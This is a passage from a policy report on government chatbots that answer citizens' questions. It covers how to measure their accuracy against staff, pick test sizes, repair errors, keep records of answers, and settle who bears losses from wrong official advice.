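| Canadian tax phone lines | The agency's reviews of real calls | 94% |
| Charlie | Six test questions | 33% |
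| GOV.UK Chat | The operator's own evaluation | 90% |

### What these comparisons can justify

An operator can use the table to reject the assumption that staff are always right, but not to claim that GOV.UK Chat is better than a tax office. In both countries, outside testers asking set questions got much worse results than reviewers of real calls, so the method seems to matter at least as much as who was answering. Comparing GOV.UK Chat's figure with the Auditor General's 17 percent would also mean comparing an operator's review of its own service with an outside test of another.

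Hogan made a similar comparison in remarks quoted by CJME, a Canadian radio station, calling Charlie "a little more accurate" than an agent on personal taxes. But Charlie answered two of six questions correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 4 to 78 percent, and the agents were asked different questions.

A fair comparison would ask a chatbot and office staff the same questions and score their replies against one answer key. An auditor could ask the chatbot each of TIGTA's three questions 20 times, in several wordings, and send visitors to ask each question at 20 offices.

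A chatbot that was as accurate as human staff could still cause a different amount of harm. An employee who misunderstands a rule misleads only the people they serve, while a chatbot that consistently gets the rule wrong misleads everyone who asks about it. But an operator can correct the chatbot for everyone at once, whereas the US tax agency has to retrain staff office by office.

The comparison should also include people who never reach an agent. The Canada Revenue Agency received more than 32 million calls in 2024–25, and just over 10 million reached an agent. For many of the people who didn't get through, a chatbot that is right four times in five may be better than nothing, provided its errors aren't serious.

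### Setting a threshold

Before testing, the operator should set a separate threshold for each level of harm. A reasonable rule would allow some errors on opening hours but almost none on whether a landlord may lock out a tenant.

A score above the threshold isn't enough if the test included too few answers. The table shows how many answers a tester needs to be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below a given limit. It extends the earlier calculation for error-free tests to tests with one or two errors.

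| Limit on errors | No errors seen | One error seen | Two errors seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 answers | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The answers can be repeated answers to one high-harm question or single answers to randomly chosen questions, as long as they are independent. The tester must choose the column in advance, because someone who sees an error on the 50th answer and then extends the test until it passes will approve bad chatbots too often.

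A longer test is also less likely to fail a good chatbot. If the error limit is 5 percent and the chatbot's true error rate is 1 percent, it has a 55 percent chance of passing a test that requires 59 right answers in a row, but an 87 percent chance of passing one that allows up to two errors in 124 answers.

### Matching the repair to the cause

A repair that suits one cause may do nothing about another.

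| Cause | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers are almost equally likely | Approved fixed text, or a vote over several runs | Staff time to write and update the text, or several times the computing |
| The model changes | Pinned snapshot, then a regression test | Repeated testing, because snapshots expire |
| Someone edits the system prompt or filters | Regression test | Slower releases |
| Old and new rules are both in the index | Removing or dating the old page | An owner for every page |
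| The question leaves out a fact | A clarifying question | Some users give up |
| The guidance is thin or missing | Declining, or handing over to staff | Waiting time and salaries |

**Approved fixed text** suits rules where a mistake does serious harm. A lawyer or policy official writes the answer once, and the chatbot returns it word for word whenever it recognizes the question. Chofu, a city in western Tokyo, uses a related approach for bulky waste. Its system answers only within categories the city prepared, so that the AI doesn't make every decision (Tokyo Metropolitan Government, 2025).

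Staff at the US walk-in offices must use a tool that asks about the taxpayer's situation and then produces an approved answer, but TIGTA's visitors saw that they didn't always use it. A program can consult such a tool every time, but it first has to recognize that the question calls for it, so the tester should test fixed answers with many different wordings of the question. Charlie's record shows that fixed text also helps only with questions that somebody has foreseen.

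**Pinning a snapshot** prevents most surprise changes to the model, but it also preserves the model's existing faults until the provider retires that version.

**A regression test** runs the same questions on the old and new versions of the chatbot before the public gets the new one. Asking thirty questions ten times on each version produces 600 answers, which take 20 hours to check at two minutes each. The operator should block the release if any high-harm answer goes from right to wrong, even if average accuracy rises. The operator should also run the test after every repair, because new instructions that fix the answer about cash may break the one about tips.

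**Removing outdated pages** fixes the cause of the fault, but some people still need the old rules, for example to correct last year's tax return. An operator can keep these pages if it labels each one with the period its rule covers and the search uses that label.

**Majority voting** means running the question several times out of the user's sight and returning the most common answer. For a question with two possible answers and independent runs, the effect of five runs is:

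| Right on one run | Right after a majority vote | If all five must agree: right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 59% | Under 0.1% | 41% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% | 1% | 91% |
| 27% | 13% | 0.1% | 21% | 79% |

Voting favors whichever answer is already more common. In the worked example about refusing cash, the right answer had a 27 percent chance, and a vote would cut that to 13 percent. Voting can therefore make a chatbot more stable but less accurate, as can setting the temperature to zero. Requiring all five runs to agree is safer but leaves many people without an answer. The runs may also all make the same error if they receive the same outdated passage.

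The extra runs use more computing power and may make answers slower. GOV.UK Chat already takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and its users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers.

**A clarifying question** can supply a missing fact. Mitoyo's officials considered making residents press buttons to identify their district before asking a question, since collection days vary by district. They decided against it because too many buttons might drive people away.

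**Declining and handover** prevent harm only if the person can get the answer somewhere else. In July 2026 the Japanese city of Miyoshi tried an AI telephone line for questions about waste. *ごみ分別案内 Voice AI 実証実験結果報告書* (2026) gives an accuracy of 71.5 percent, from 93 right answers in the 130 calls that reviewers could judge. That figure excludes another 61 calls, 48 of them because the city hadn't prepared the information needed. Counting those 61, callers got a right answer in about 49 percent of the 191 calls sampled.

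Miyoshi counts it as an improvement in quality when the AI declines an uncertain question and refers it to staff. That is right for safety, but the city's figure of 74.4 percent for calls handled properly includes 39 in which the AI handled its inability to answer correctly but didn't transfer the caller, so those callers still didn't know what to do with their rubbish.

Staff also have to be available for handover. Kyoto City's *クリーンセンターへの持込ごみに関するＡＩ電話自動応答サービスの導入* (2026) announced a trial telephone line for October to December 2026. The line passes unresolved questions to staff from nine to five on weekdays. At other times it can only tell callers whom to contact and when. In Miyoshi, 54 percent of calls came outside weekday office hours. GOV.UK Chat can't yet hand users over, though the Government Digital Service is working on it.

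### Why a disclaimer changes no answer

Showing a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" beside the reply doesn't change the model, the passages it is given or the probability of each word it generates. A chatbot that misleads 27 people in 100 will still mislead 27 in 100 after the notice is added.

A notice can change what people do next. GOV.UK Chat's users appreciated features that made it easy to check an answer at its source. But the notice is the same on right and wrong answers, so users can't tell from it which ones to check, and someone who checks every answer might as well have started with the official page.

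Mitoyo's officials regretted forgetting to tell residents not to act on the trial chatbot's answers. Without that notice, they felt obliged to publish a correction for every error, and in the early days they worked until around midnight to do so. Such a notice is reasonable for a short experiment but defeats the purpose of a permanent service, since people ask about waste collection so they can act on the answer.

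An answer is more useful when it states the condition. "You won't have to repay it if your total taxable income is below the limit" would have helped the pensioner more than a flat "no" followed by a link.

### Records that let someone reconstruct an answer

When a person disputes an answer months later, the operator needs to know what the chatbot told them and why. For each reply, it should keep:

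- the full conversation, exactly as the user saw it
- the date, time and time zone
- the model version and settings, including which model handled the request
- the system prompt and filters in force
- the retrieved passages, with the version of each page
- whether the reply came from a cache

The conversation shows what the person read, and the other records help explain it. If the snapshot is still available, the operator can run the question 20 times with the same instructions and passages to see whether the disputed answer was typical or rare. Twenty right answers wouldn't prove that the person misremembered.

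The operator must also keep records long enough for errors to come to light. The US tax agency keeps call recordings for 60 days, according to TIGTA's review of its phone lines, but a taxpayer may learn of an error only when a notice arrives much later. Keeping records longer means storing more personal information, so the operator should remove details it doesn't need and limit who can read the rest.

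The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, adopted the nonbinding Recommendation 2022-3, *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies*, in June 2022. It advises agencies to let users obtain a written record of the exchange with the date and time, to correct the tools promptly, and to keep a public archive that explains the changes. The recommendation predates ChatGPT, and its advice to publish the questions and answers works best for scripted tools. A generative chatbot has no finite list of answers to publish, so the individual record is more important.

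An operator that buys its chatbot can keep these records only if the supplier provides them and gives notice of changes. The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, calls for contracts to require suppliers to notify federal agencies before adding new AI features or components. A supplier might argue that a new version of the same model is neither a new feature nor a new component, so the contract should require notice of changes to the model, system prompt, filters, embedding model and search settings. The notice should come early enough for the operator to run the regression test.

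Buyers can also reward good design when they choose a supplier. Miyazaki City's *評価基準*, the Japanese city's scoring rules for an AI guidance system, gives up to 20 of 100 points for answer quality, which includes limiting wrong answers and referring questions the system can't answer to the right department. Another 10 points depend on how smoothly the system switches users to staff.

### Who bears the loss

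In the United States, a person who follows wrong official advice usually bears the loss. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1990 decision in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder on a disability pension, wanted to know how much he could earn without losing it. Navy personnel staff told him the old rule, which Congress had changed, and gave him a form that repeated it. He took extra work as a bus driver, earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

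Richmond argued estoppel, a doctrine that can stop a party from going back on a statement that someone else reasonably relied on. The Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only when Congress has authorized them, and an employee's mistake doesn't change that. The justices also worried that agencies would give the public less advice if they had to pay for their errors. They didn't decide whether estoppel could succeed against the government in other kinds of cases.

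Other legal remedies are narrow too. The federal law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims based on misrepresentation. Tax law cancels a penalty caused by wrong written advice that an agency employee gave in reply to a specific written request. The taxpayer still owes the tax, though, and it isn't clear that a chatbot counts as an employee.

The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, whose research led to the Administrative Conference's recommendation, criticize this arrangement. In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), they argue that agencies' online tools present complicated law as if it were simple, and so sometimes deviate from it. People without advisers are the most likely to trust the tool and have the least protection when it is wrong, while wealthier people can pay for professional advice, which may also shield them from penalties. Inconsistent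 answers would make this worse, because two people who asked the same question and trusted the answer could end up with different tax bills.

The Court's position has some merit, because otherwise taxpayers would pay for every mistake and people could invent conversations. The second reason is weaker if an agency keeps a record of every exchange, because it can then check whether its chatbot gave the advice.

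Companies have less protection, because a customer can sue under the ordinary law of contract, negligence or consumer protection, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada. A company can also honor the terms its chatbot gave, whereas an agency often has no power to pay a benefit that the law doesn't allow. Still, few customers will go to court over a small sum, and those who do will need evidence of the chatbot's answer.

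This is a reason for a public body to set a stricter threshold for questions about money and eligibility, where it may be unable to put a mistake right. It may have more freedom over penalties. Under Recommendation 2022-3, agencies should consider whether people who relied on an automated answer in good faith should have a defense against penalties, and should tell users prominently what the agency has decided. With such a defense, a shopkeeper who refused cash because of a wrong answer from the city's chatbot would still have to start accepting cash, but might not have to pay the fine.
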